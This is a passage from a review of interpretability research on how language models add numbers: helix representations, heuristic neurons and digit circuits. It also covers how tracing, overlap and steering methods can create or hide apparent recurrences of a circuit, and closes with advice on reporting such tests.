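They intervened on only one of the three, the citation. Suppressing the lookup-table feature changed the predicted year, mainly through its effect on later features for the sum. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. The second result is more convincing because 9+9 ends in 8, so the researchers could predict the new digit in advance.

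The citation's graph also contained five features that the researchers recognised from simple sums. These combined with two groups of features about the journal, one for journals founded around 1960 and another for founding years ending in 0. As in 36+59, one group represented an approximate value and the other an exact last digit. This example therefore meets all three standards of recurrence, although a single citation is a small sample.

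Lindsey and colleagues don't know what makes Haiku add in these contexts, or how it selects the numbers to add. They leave both questions for future work.

An addition can also be a step in a longer calculation. On the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Haiku answered 27. The features for 4+5 promoted the answer "9", but they also activated features that used 9 in the multiplication. Other features, which responded to the type of expression, helped determine which effect prevailed. Lindsey and colleagues call the graph for this prompt suggestive.

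### Numbers on a helix

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the two-path circuit in an open-weight model. That would require a graph of a two-digit sum and tests that suppress the size path and the last-digit path separately. The closest result comes from Anthropic's 18-layer research model, whose graph for 36+59 has the same structure as Haiku's. The lookup-table features in the 2025 joint account's addition graphs are weaker evidence, because the transcoder may partly cause them.

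The newest study of addition in open-weight models, *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), looks at the geometry of the models' internal activity. It re-examines the proposal in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) that models arrange numbers on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and add them by rotation. Both studies used GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have 6 to 8 billion parameters.

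A position on a helix records both how far along the spring a number is and how far around. Kantamneni and Tegmark's version has one straight direction and four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100:

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100]

The nine numbers in brackets describe the position of a, and the fitted matrix C converts them into a vector in the residual stream. On the circle with period 10, all numbers ending in the same digit share a position.

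The Clock algorithm adds two numbers by adding their angles. On the period-10 circle, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. The sum is 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of numbers ending in 5. On the period-100 circle, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95.

This resembles the two paths in Haiku. The period-10 circle encodes the last digit, while the straight direction and the period-100 circle encode the size. A model that could read the period-100 circle only roughly could still place the sum near 95.

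To test whether models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave them a prompt with one number changed, then replaced the activity at that number with activity for the original number, either recorded or calculated from the helix. The table shows how much each replacement raised the raw score of the original answer at the most effective layer. The last column is a comparison that uses the nine directions in which the activity varies most, so it has as many dimensions as the helix but assumes no shape.

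| Task | Recorded activity | Helix | Nine main directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| whether a is odd or even | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| solve x − a = 0 for x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

The helix reproduced about 86% of the effect of the recorded activity for addition and about 95% for subtraction. It did worse than the nine main directions on three of the other tasks, so the models probably also represent numbers in other ways. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no causal effect, so the good results aren't just due to the formula's flexibility.

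Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and later MLP layers turn it into an answer. When they replaced the inputs of the most influential neurons with values calculated from the helix formula, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real values.

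That is a large share, but it leaves out the central step. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the model starts with helices for the two numbers and ends with a helix for their sum, but they couldn't isolate the operation that rotates one by the other. They suggest that the model uses identities such as cos(a+b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b). Lookup-table features could in principle produce the same result by storing the correct final position for each combination of digits. The helix for the sum also had less causal effect in Llama than in the other two models, so Llama may rely partly on other methods.

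Kumar and colleagues tested the geometry more strictly. For quantities such as the last digit of the answer, they tested whether a probe could read the quantity at the equals sign, whether the activity formed a definite shape, whether that shape belonged to the quantity itself, and whether the output depended on that shape. In all 338 cases where the evidence clearly favoured one shape, the shape was either a helix of varying width or a torus, which combines two circles. This refines the earlier proposal without contradicting it.

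Only 46 of 1,330 cases passed all four tests. In 81% of cases, the shape seemed to come from a related quantity. For example, the last digit of 36+59 depends on the 6 and the 9, so a circle for the answer's last digit may only reflect the model's representation of those two digits.

The helix is stronger than the figure of 46 suggests. Each case had to meet several strict thresholds, and a quantity fully determined by others tends to fail the third test whether or not the model uses it. Shapes that came from related quantities affected the output about as often as the rest. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that every circle found by a probe is a separate step in the calculation.

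### Symbols, word problems and code

A model could use the same representation of numbers in every format but different neurons to add them. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this by giving three Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the same problems as bare symbols, word problems and Python code.

They built on *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), a study of Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Nikankin and colleagues argue that these models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised list of answers. Each heuristic is a simple rule that one or more neurons implement. For example, one neuron is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it promotes the numbers in that range. Many such rules apply to each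 problem, and together they promote the right answer more than any other.

Nikankin and colleagues found a circuit of attention heads and MLP layers for each of the four basic operations. In Llama 3 8B, each circuit alone reproduced an average of 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high performance. A program matched 91% of these neurons to at least one heuristic, meaning that the neuron's activity overlapped sufficiently with the sums the heuristic covers.

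The labels also predicted which problems a neuron matters for. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than it fell on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall to zero because several heuristics support each answer.

Naganna and colleagues searched for the most influential neurons separately in each format. The overlap between formats was greatest when they kept only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, so the most influential neurons were also the most widely shared. They then replaced the activity of all the other late-layer neurons with its average. With about 100 to 500 neurons per layer left intact, the model could add and subtract almost as well as the full model. Performance fell quickly when they switched off only the shared neurons, but switching off random neurons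 had little effect.

The researchers also looked at problems that a model solved in one format but not in another. For example, Llama might solve a sum written as Python code but fail when the same sum is written in bare symbols. They copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

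Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activity in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. However, the copied activity may already have contained the answer. They copied from layer 16 onwards, and a probe could read the answer in all three formats by layer 19 of the 8B model. The transfer therefore shows that these neurons influence the output in the same way in each format, but not that they calculated the answer in the same way.

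Among the shared addition neurons in Llama 3 8B, 53.9% belonged to exactly the same heuristic families in all three formats. For the other operations, only 20–25% did, although the families usually overlapped in part. The next table gives the number of neurons in two families that roughly correspond to Haiku's paths. A neuron can belong to both.

| What the neuron responds to in addition | Symbols | Code | Word problems |
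|---|---|---|---|
| The remainder of the sum after division by some number | 596 | 606 | 558 |
| The range in which the sum lies | 387 | 389 | 411 |

The last digit is the remainder after division by 10, but the first family also includes remainders for other divisors. The similar counts suggest that Llama uses both kinds of information in every format. They don't show that the two kinds form separate paths, because the study didn't suppress one family and measure the effect on the other.

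The earlier part of the calculation may depend more on format. Naganna and colleagues cite work by Mamidanna and colleagues (2025), who found a small set of attention connections that bring the numbers to the last token in bare sums but aren't sufficient for word problems or code. A model may therefore need different mechanisms to find the numbers in each format, even if it then adds them with many of the same neurons. How Haiku finds the numbers when it completes a citation also remains unexplained.

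### Longer numbers and subtraction

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, came closer to testing Haiku's division of labour, although they didn't trace circuits with transcoders. They studied three-digit addition and subtraction in Llama 3 8B and 70B and OLMo 2 7B. These models treat a number such as 578 as a single token, so they have to produce all three digits at once.

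They looked for neurons whose activity depended on the digits in one position. In 347+231, for example, a neuron for the units should respond to 7+1 and ignore the other digits. They then copied the activity of the units neurons from 261+512=773 into 347+231=578. If the units circuit is separate, the answer should become 573.

The table shows how often the intervention changed only the intended digit.

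| Model and operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B, addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B, addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B, subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

The intended change was the most common one in nearly every case, and changes to the wrong digit were mostly rare. This is good causal evidence that three open-weight models handle the last digit at least partly separately, as Haiku does. The reported rates are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of seven thresholds for selecting neurons. The circuits are also large. In Llama 3 8B, on average about 60% of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of them, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

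The models differ more clearly from Haiku in how they find the rest of the number. Haiku's graph contains an estimate of the whole sum, whereas Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for the tens and hundreds. Their main experiment excluded sums with carrying, so they tested these separately in Llama 3 8B. For example, they copied the units activity from 347+415, where 7+5 makes 12, into 347+231. The answer would become 582 if the units circuit also controlled the carried 1, or 572 if it controlled only the last digit.

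Answers of the second kind gained far more probability, so the carry seems to depend on something outside the units circuit. That could be a size estimate, as in Haiku, or a dedicated carry signal. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) provides some evidence for such a signal in sums of several numbers. It found that a model's internal activity clusters by the digit the model is about to write, and that each cluster divides further by the carry from the column to the right.

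Changing the operation altered the neurons more than changing the format did. Among the 100 neurons that Baeumel and colleagues ranked highest in each layer, addition and subtraction shared 19% for the units digit, 9.2% for the tens and 19.8% for the hundreds. Two random sets of that size would share less than 1%, so the overlap is above chance, but most of the neurons differ. Nikankin and colleagues also found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. The helix worked about as well for subtraction as for addition, which suggests that the two operations share a representation of numbers but process it with largely different neurons.

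### Different descriptions of one computation?

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research into work that supports an algorithm, such as the Clock, and work that supports a bag of heuristics. The choice of models can't explain this division, because Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and so did Nikankin and colleagues. The two groups may have described the same computation at different levels.

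| Account | What corresponds to Haiku's size path | What corresponds to Haiku's last-digit path |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristics (Nikankin and colleagues) | neurons for ranges of numbers | neurons for remainders and digit patterns |
| Helix (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | the straight direction and the period-100 circle | the period-10 circle, helped by periods 2 and 5 |
| Digit circuits (Baeumel and colleagues) | tens and hundreds circuits, only in part | the units circuit |

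A neuron could read the period-10 circle and be active only near the position for 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as reading the helix, while Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a heuristic for sums ending in 5. Baeumel and colleagues examined some of the highest-ranked neurons in their own circuits and found examples of this kind. The units circuit had a neuron for even results, and the hundreds circuit had one for results from 900 to 999.

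Ameisen and colleagues think their findings broadly agree with Nikankin and colleagues' heuristic account. Features that respond to one of the numbers match the operand heuristics in that account, and features for the sum match the result heuristics. The graph adds a lookup-table step between them and an order for the steps. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of heuristics, so the order is a substantive difference between the accounts, unless the transcoder partly produces it.

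Ameisen and colleagues also see the helix as complementary to their account, because some of their features have operand plots much like those of Kantamneni and Tegmark's neurons. But some important features in Haiku respond to numbers that begin with 9 or with 95, and a few repeating cycles can't describe those features. So even if Haiku does represent numbers as a helix, that is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

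None of these descriptions can apply unchanged to models that split numbers into digits. Gemma 2 9B reads 347 as three tokens and writes an answer one digit at a time, so when it begins to answer 347+231, it needs only the 5 of 578. At that point, Baeumel and colleagues found a large circuit for the hundreds digit, one for the tens digit that shrank sharply after a few layers, and none for the units digit. They suggest that the tens circuit checks whether there is a 1 to carry. Gemma can leave the last digit until it has written the first two, whereas Haiku worked out the last digit of 95 alongside the size of the sum.

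## How far can the measuring method create or hide a recurrence?

Researchers have described addition in the same models as a helix or as a bag of heuristics, depending on how they measured it. The choice of method matters just as much when testing whether a mechanism recurs, because a coarse method can find the same circuit on almost any two prompts, and a very fine one can miss a mechanism the model uses on both.

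### How high is a high overlap?

The Jaccard index (shared parts divided by all the parts in either circuit) is hard to interpret without knowing how much overlap to expect by chance. Suppose a model has 1,000 parts, and the circuits for two wordings of a question have 40 parts each and share 24. The index is 24/56, or 0.43. Two random sets of 40 would share one or two parts, for an index of about 0.02, so 0.43 is far above chance.

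Overlap above chance is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because some parts of a model are active whatever the prompt is. To interpret the 0.43 overlap between the two wordings, we need two other scores. The first is the overlap between two samples of the same task in the same wording. If that is only 0.45, the rewording has changed almost nothing, and most of the mismatch is noise. The second is the overlap with an unrelated task, such as closing a bracket. If that is 0.40, the two wordings share little that is specific to the question, but if it is 0.05, they share a great deal.

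Birardi and Paulo found an above-chance overlap of 0.465 between prompts about different US states, but they did not compare domains. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* cites an earlier example of the same problem, a 2024 result by Merullo and colleagues in GPT-2 Medium. A circuit for working out who receives something in a sentence shared 78% of its attention heads with a circuit for a task about coloured objects. Such an overlap might mean that the two tasks use one algorithm, or only that most tasks need those heads.

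### Large parts recur everywhere, small parts hardly at all

To separate these possibilities, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* traced circuits on 1,000 examples of each of six tasks, including two-digit addition, true-or-false logic and science exam questions. It used five open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with up to 4 billion parameters.

For each example, they estimated how much each part of the model influenced the answer and kept the top 10%. They defined a task's circuit as the parts kept in at least half of its examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP layers, and once with single neurons. A model has at most 1,188 attention heads and MLP layers combined, but more than 200,000 neurons.

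The table shows how much of an example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit, and how much more accuracy a model lost when the researchers disabled the task's own circuit than when they disabled another task's. Each cell gives results from two tracing methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

| | Heads and MLP layers | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that recurs across the task (median) | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
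| Extra accuracy lost by disabling the task's own circuit (percentage points) | 0.7 / 5.4 | 29.4 / 26.8 |

With the large parts, nearly the same circuit appeared on every addition problem, but much of it also appeared on the science questions. Disabling another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as disabling its own. A researcher who saw only the 88.6% would report a recurring mechanism, but might have found little more than the parts the model needs to work at all.

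Neurons gave the opposite result, with few recurring from one example to the next. Even 4% is well above chance, though, because if each example's circuit were a random tenth of the neurons, practically none would appear in half of 1,000 examples. The few that recurred mattered much more for their own task than for others.

The size of the parts explains some of the contrast. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same layer without sharing any neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Of these, 14 were whole MLP layers, and one was an attention head that mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text.

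Addition was a partial exception. The researchers isolated the heads and layers that appeared on every addition problem but were missing from another task's circuit. Disabling them removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining tasks, disabling the equivalent heads and layers reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on their own, or more. Finding the same heads and layers on many sums is therefore better evidence of a task-specific mechanism than the same finding would be for multiple-choice questions.

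Attribution graphs use features. In Gemma-2-2B, the researchers found that features from sparse autoencoders were only slightly more consistent than neurons and about as specific. They did not test cross-layer transcoders. If transcoder features behave similarly, two graphs of the same task will often share few features, and some mechanisms that do recur will fail the strictest standard of recurrence.

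These results also affect how to read the findings about attention heads. Maar and colleagues informally tested whether their two rhyme heads in Gemma 2 9B were specific to rhyming, and found that the heads contributed little to question answering. Ma and Rui compared their five copying heads in Gemma 3 27B with random heads, which doesn't show whether those heads copy anything besides rhymes.

### Rewording a rating prompt

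In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wording directly. They traced the circuits open-weight models use to rate text from 1 to 5, for example on how grammatical a sentence is, then repeated the tracing with a reworded instruction. In a second version, they also renamed the labels in the prompt, changing "Sentence:" to "Input:".

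The table shows the Jaccard overlap with the original circuit, as a percentage, for the 200 most influential connections.

| Model and what it rated | Instruction reworded | Labels renamed as well |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 73.0 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity of two sentences | 66.5 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whether one sentence follows from another | 74.9 | 52.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 55.0 | 42.4 |
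| Gemma-3-12B, similarity of two sentences | 54.3 | 49.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B, whether one sentence follows from another | 53.5 | 44.4 |

For the 74.9% case, circuits from two halves of the original data overlapped by 65% to 70%, while random connections overlapped by less than 5%. Rewording the instruction therefore changed the circuit no more than using different examples did.

Feldhus and colleagues treat the overlap between halves as a ceiling, but the 74.9% overlap between wordings is above it. A likely reason is that the halves contain different sentences, and only half as many, while both wordings were presumably applied to the same sentences. Tracing the original wording on a full-sized set of new sentences would give a fairer ceiling.

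Renaming the labels lowered the overlap by another 5 to 24 percentage points, though it should matter even less to someone reading the prompt. Circuits for different rating tasks overlapped by 24% to 49%, so on sentence similarity, Qwen's circuit after the renaming resembled the original about as much as it would resemble the circuit for another task. Part of what had recurred was tied to the labels. Similarly, part of the overlap between prompts that all contain "the capital of the state containing" could be tied to that wording.

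The overlap also depends on what researchers count. When they ignored the connections and compared only the heads and layers, the overlap rose from 74.9% to 86.0%. With the labels renamed, this looser overlap was still 62.5%, so the model was using many of the same parts with different connections between them.

### A common core that may belong to the dataset

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a middle case, in which a core of features recurs while the rest of the circuit varies. They used cross-layer transcoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B to build attribution graphs that explain the score of a linear probe for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning or truthfulness, rather than the next token.

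For each concept, the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature in the graphs of 100 prompts. The outer parts of the graphs differed from prompt to prompt.

A random feature is a weak baseline, because most features are inactive on most prompts and so can't predict much. This matters for the most informative sentiment feature, which was present in 87 of 100 cases but was about equally active on positive and negative text. Palit and colleagues conclude that it detects the type of text, which in this dataset was film reviews.

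A feature for reasoning was more specific. It appeared in the graphs of 71 prompts that required reasoning and in none that required recalling a single fact. But it responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", which were common in the reasoning questions. So a feature can recur within a task and be absent from the contrasting task, yet still reflect the questions' wording.

The circuit found also depends on which output the graph is built to explain. On the toxicity prompts, disabling features that appeared only in the probe's graph cut Gemma's average probe score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Disabling features that appeared only in the next token's graph changed that token every time and hardly affected the score. The graphs for "Austin", "rabbit" and "95" all explain next tokens, so the common core in the probe graphs is only indirect evidence about those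 three graphs.

### Two tracing methods, two circuits

Comparisons between models usually involve a change of method too, since different groups study different models, so they can miss a mechanism that the models share. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The heads and layers that EAP-IG and RelP selected for the same task in the same model had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

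Feldhus and colleagues found better agreement between two methods that differ only in how they calculate gradients, with 42% of connections in common. They also compared both with ACDC, a slower method that removes connections one at a time and measures the damage. On just ten pairs of prompts, ACDC's overlap with either method was 2% to 5%, which was still above chance. A model may contain several routes to the same answer, so the methods could each find a genuine one and still disagree about which connections matter.

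Tracing can also fail on one wording of a prompt and work on another. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 Small, in which the model has to name the person who receives something. Tracing the original sentence did not yield a small circuit that reproduced the model's answer, but tracing some of its paraphrases did, and these circuits also worked on the original sentence. A researcher who traced only the original might have concluded that it did not use the usual mechanism.

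They blame two approximations in the estimate for each connection, which is noisy on a single prompt and leaves out how connections work in combination. Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise, which is one reason a circuit traced on a whole dataset can be more reliable than one traced on a single prompt. In GPT-2 Small, a circuit for the whole task with 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections recovered about 65% of the model's performance, while single-prompt circuits of the same size recovered less than 50% on average.

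Even the score for how well a circuit works can mislead. The usual one is

(circuit − corrupted) / (model − corrupted)

where each term measures performance, and "corrupted" is the model's performance on a prompt without the crucial information. On one multiple-choice question, the model scored −0.04, the corrupted prompt −0.16 and the circuit 0.10. The result is about 2.2, as if the circuit had recovered more than twice the model's performance. In fact, the circuit favoured the correct answer and the model did not. The score is so large because the model gained only 0.12 from the crucial information. Wu and Barez propose a score that penalises deviations in either direction, and it gives this circuit zero.

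### One intervention in seven setups

Steering experiments avoid overlap scores but require other choices. Jacopin tried eight steering strengths at every token position for each of seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. The table gives the highest probability that the injected word reached in each combination.

| Model | Transcoder features | Probability before steering | Best strength | Increase | Best probability |
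|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 426,000 | 0.000000048 | 25 | 9,974,880 times | 0.482 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 524,000 | 0.0000011 | 25 | 806,260 times | 0.853 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 16,000 per layer | 0.00000027 | 25 | 33,860 times | 0.0091 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20,000 per layer | 0.000000029 | 1 | 157 times | 0.0000045 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20,000 per layer | 0.00000011 | 5 | 16.4 times | 0.0000018 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20,000 per layer | 0.00000027 | 10 | 5.4 times | 0.0000015 |
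| Qwen3 1.7B | 20,000 per layer | 0.00000021 | 2.5 | 3.8 times | 0.00000082 |

The effect would seem dramatic in a test of Llama alone and barely noticeable in a test of the last setup alone. The increases are also misleading by themselves, because a 33,860-fold increase still left the word with a probability below 1%.

Jacopin attributes the size of the effect to the transcoder rather than the model. His table only partly supports this, because the Gemma and Llama transcoders come from one developer and the Qwen transcoders from another, so the type of model changed along with the source of the transcoder. The best comparison is within one model, Qwen3 0.6B, where the smaller transcoder raised the probability of the injected word "myself" to 0.0091 and the larger one raised it only to 0.0000015.

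That comparison depends heavily on the feature injected. In the smaller transcoder, Jacopin first used the feature that best represented the whole rhyme group, which raised the word's probability to 3.5 times its baseline. The feature most similar to the word itself raised it to 33,860 times baseline. In the setups that started from a rhyme in "-teen", the rhyme-group feature worked better by a factor of three. There is no general rule for picking the right feature, so a failure with one hand-picked feature is weak evidence that a mechanism is absent.

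The best strength ranged from 1 to 25. In the setup where 1 was best, every increase weakened the effect. A study that used one fixed strength for all models would therefore have underestimated the effect in most of them.

This raises a doubt about Maar and colleagues' comparison of 23 models, which used the same multiplier throughout. Jacopin points out that their steering vector ranges in length from 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. The objection is weaker than this range makes it seem, because the vector is the difference between two averages of the model's own activity and is naturally longer in models with larger activity. A multiplier of 1.5 means one and a half times that difference in every model.

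### What random features can do

Pushing the model hard in any direction might produce an effect. In each of the Gemma, Llama and smaller-transcoder Qwen setups, Jacopin tested this by replacing the injected feature with ten random features and ten random directions of the same length. None of the 60 replacements raised the target word's probability above 0.00007 at any position.

Each random feature also promotes a word of its own. In 25 of 30 cases, the effect on that word was greatest at the final token, and in the other five it was negligible everywhere.

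The size of the effect is more informative than its location. In Gemma and Llama, the chosen feature raised its word from hundreds of times to more than 100,000 times as high as any random feature raised its own word. In Qwen, the ratio was only about four, so the result is weak evidence of what that particular feature means.

Jacopin originally required random features to raise the target word's probability to no more than ten times its baseline. Only Gemma passed. The targets in the other two setups were "that" and "myself", common words that many random pushes raised to between 10 and 200 times a tiny baseline. He replaced the criterion with a limit on the absolute probability and disclosed the change.

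He also ran the procedure on copies of Gemma with random weights or with the trained weights shuffled. The largest increase was 3.5-fold with random weights and 99-fold with shuffled weights, compared with almost ten-million-fold in the real model. This suggests that the procedure can't produce an increase that large in a network that has learned nothing.

Comparing a result with a base rate can be as informative as comparing it with a random feature. In Llama, about 1.0% of the features active at the newlines pointed to the coming rhyme, compared with 2.1% at tokens in the middle of a line. Without the mid-line figure, the newline figure could be mistaken for weak evidence of planning. Such features were not meaningfully more common at the newline in any of the seven setups.

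### Features that were never active

The Haiku experiment suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" features that were active at the newline. But the features Jacopin suppressed were inactive in all seven setups at the position where his steering worked. Subtracting an inactive feature pushes the model in the opposite direction rather than removing anything, and the model may never move in that direction by itself.

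This push was sometimes essential. When he left it out and only injected the new word's feature, one Qwen setup kept 96% of the effect, another kept a third, and another kept a fourteenth. Two experiments that both use "suppress and inject" can therefore test different things. If researchers reported whether each feature was active beforehand, readers could tell which kind of test they had run.

A feature can appear active when the model's activity is read from the wrong place. Jacopin's earlier code read it just after the MLP layer, although the transcoder had been trained on the activity just before that layer. The code gave three rhyme features in Gemma activations of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36 at the final token. When the activity was read from the correct place, all three activations were exactly zero.

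The steering results did not reveal this error, because steering uses only the directions that features write, not the calculation that determines whether they are active. A reconstruction test did reveal it. With the correct input, the transcoder's imitation of the layer 25 MLP output had a cosine similarity of 0.945 with the real output (1 means the same direction), but with the wrong input, the imitation was worse than predicting zero.

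Smaller problems also changed the numbers. On Qwen3, the code at one point measured the probability of "self" instead of "myself". A change in the surrounding software lowered one headline probability from 0.777 to 0.687, even though the model weights were identical.

### How a cross-layer transcoder could skip a step

A transcoder can mislead researchers even when they use it correctly. Palit and colleagues warn that an attribution graph can't show anything the transcoder has merged or left out. Wu and Barez doubt that transcoders always capture how the model computes its output.

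A cross-layer transcoder can easily reach the right output by a different route from the model's. Suppose that layer 6 of a model computes Texas from Dallas, and layer 12 computes Austin from Texas (the layer numbers are invented). A per-layer transcoder would normally need a feature at each of these layers, because each feature writes only to its own layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, a single Dallas feature at layer 6 could write "Texas" to the output of layer 6 and "Austin" to the output of layer 12.

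Both outputs would be correct with one active feature instead of two, and training would favour this solution because it penalises feature activity. The graph would then show a direct link from Dallas to Austin, even though the model itself had used Texas as an intermediate step.

A later step can be skipped only when it follows regularly from the earlier feature. A feature writes a fixed direction to each layer, scaled by how active it is, so it can't write "Austin" for a prompt about a capital and something else for a prompt about a governor. This makes steps that depend on another part of the prompt harder to skip, which may be why Texas does appear in Haiku's graph.

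If a new graph lacks a bridge entity, the model may still have used one. A graph can also show a path that the model doesn't use. Haiku's graph contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin, and the transcoder may have created part of it. To check, researchers could remove Texas from the original model's activity and measure how much of Austin's probability remains. They could also compare the graph with one from a per-layer transcoder, which can't skip layers, or with a circuit of the model's own neurons.

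Comparisons between the two kinds of transcoder can also depend on how features are ranked. On Llama, Jacopin first found almost no effect from steering with a cross-layer transcoder, while steering with a per-layer one raised the target's probability by 0.986. He had ranked the cross-layer features only by what they wrote to their own layer. When he ranked them by their strongest contribution to any layer, the effect rose to between 0.87 and 0.92.

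### Checking the tool on a known mechanism

Researchers can best test a tool on a mechanism they already understand from other methods. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this with the GPT-2 prompt about a war that began in 1711. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien worked out part of how GPT-2 Small picks a later year to complete this prompt. They found MLP neurons that together suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it.

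Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, about 79 of which were active at a time. It achieved a token accuracy of 59%, which they describe as consistent with Anthropic's results. They made a graph for the 1711 prompt and selected the most influential features. Then they varied the starting year and calculated how strongly each feature promoted every possible two-digit ending. For a feature f at layer ℓ, the effect on a token t is

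effect(f, t) = (a_f × sum of f's output directions from layer ℓ onwards) · u_t

where a_f is the feature's activity and u_t is the direction that raises the score of token t.

Many features promoted late years and suppressed early ones, as in the earlier study, but the match was only partial. The neurons adjusted to the starting year, whereas some of the most influential features hardly did. The feature that contributed most to the ending "18" mainly promoted numbers above 60, so it could favour 62 even after a starting year of 90. Another influential feature, ranked 14th of 137, promoted small numbers and suppressed large ones, which is wrong for the task.

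Other features worked only for starting years close to 11, and one worked only for 11 itself. Goodfire suspect there are many similar features for other years. If so, graphs for 1711 and 1750 would contain different features even though the same neurons handle both. The tool would then hide a recurrence by dividing one general mechanism into many special cases.

The labels were unreliable too. The texts that most activated the feature favouring numbers above 60 suggested that it responds to the larger of several years, but its calculated effect depended little on the starting year. Researchers who label features by reading such texts, as most do, could have described this one as a comparison of two years. Goodfire can't explain the discrepancy, though they note that they calculated each feature's effect in isolation.

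The replicators also selected all their features from one prompt, while Hanna, Liu and Variengien had combined many. The replicators think a larger set might have produced a cleaner circuit. Their results support using the tool to find candidate features. They give less support for treating those features as the model's real steps, and they can't reveal skipped steps, because the replication examined only features at the final token and their total effect on the output.

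### What a recurrence test should report

Suppose researchers claim that a new model stores its rhymes at the newline, because replacing the activity there changed the rhyme in 60% of couplets. A useful report would start with how many couplets they tried, how they chose them, and how many the model could rhyme at all, because the 60% might describe ten couplets selected from a thousand.

A good report would give the success rate with and without the intervention, in the same units. A rise from 2% to 60% is convincing, while "a thirtyfold increase" could also mean a rise from 0.01% to 0.3%. If the researchers tried several layers, strengths or features, they should report all the results and not count a couplet as a success just because one setting worked. It is better to choose the setting on some couplets and measure the effect on others.

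The controls would include random interventions of the same size and a replacement taken from a couplet with the same rhyme, which should leave the rhyme unchanged. Jacopin included the same-rhyme control in his patching experiment. A claim about shared parts would also require measuring the overlap between two samples of couplets and the overlap with an unrelated task.

Researchers who find no effect should state the smallest effect they could have detected, as Jacopin does, and show that the method works somewhere in the same model. For example, they could show that replacing the activity at the last word of the first line changes the rhyme.

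Finally, they would repeat the test with a second method that could fail for different reasons. Two transcoders with the same design may both miss the same step, so agreement between them is weak evidence. Agreement between a transcoder graph and a patching experiment, which needs no transcoder, would be much stronger evidence.
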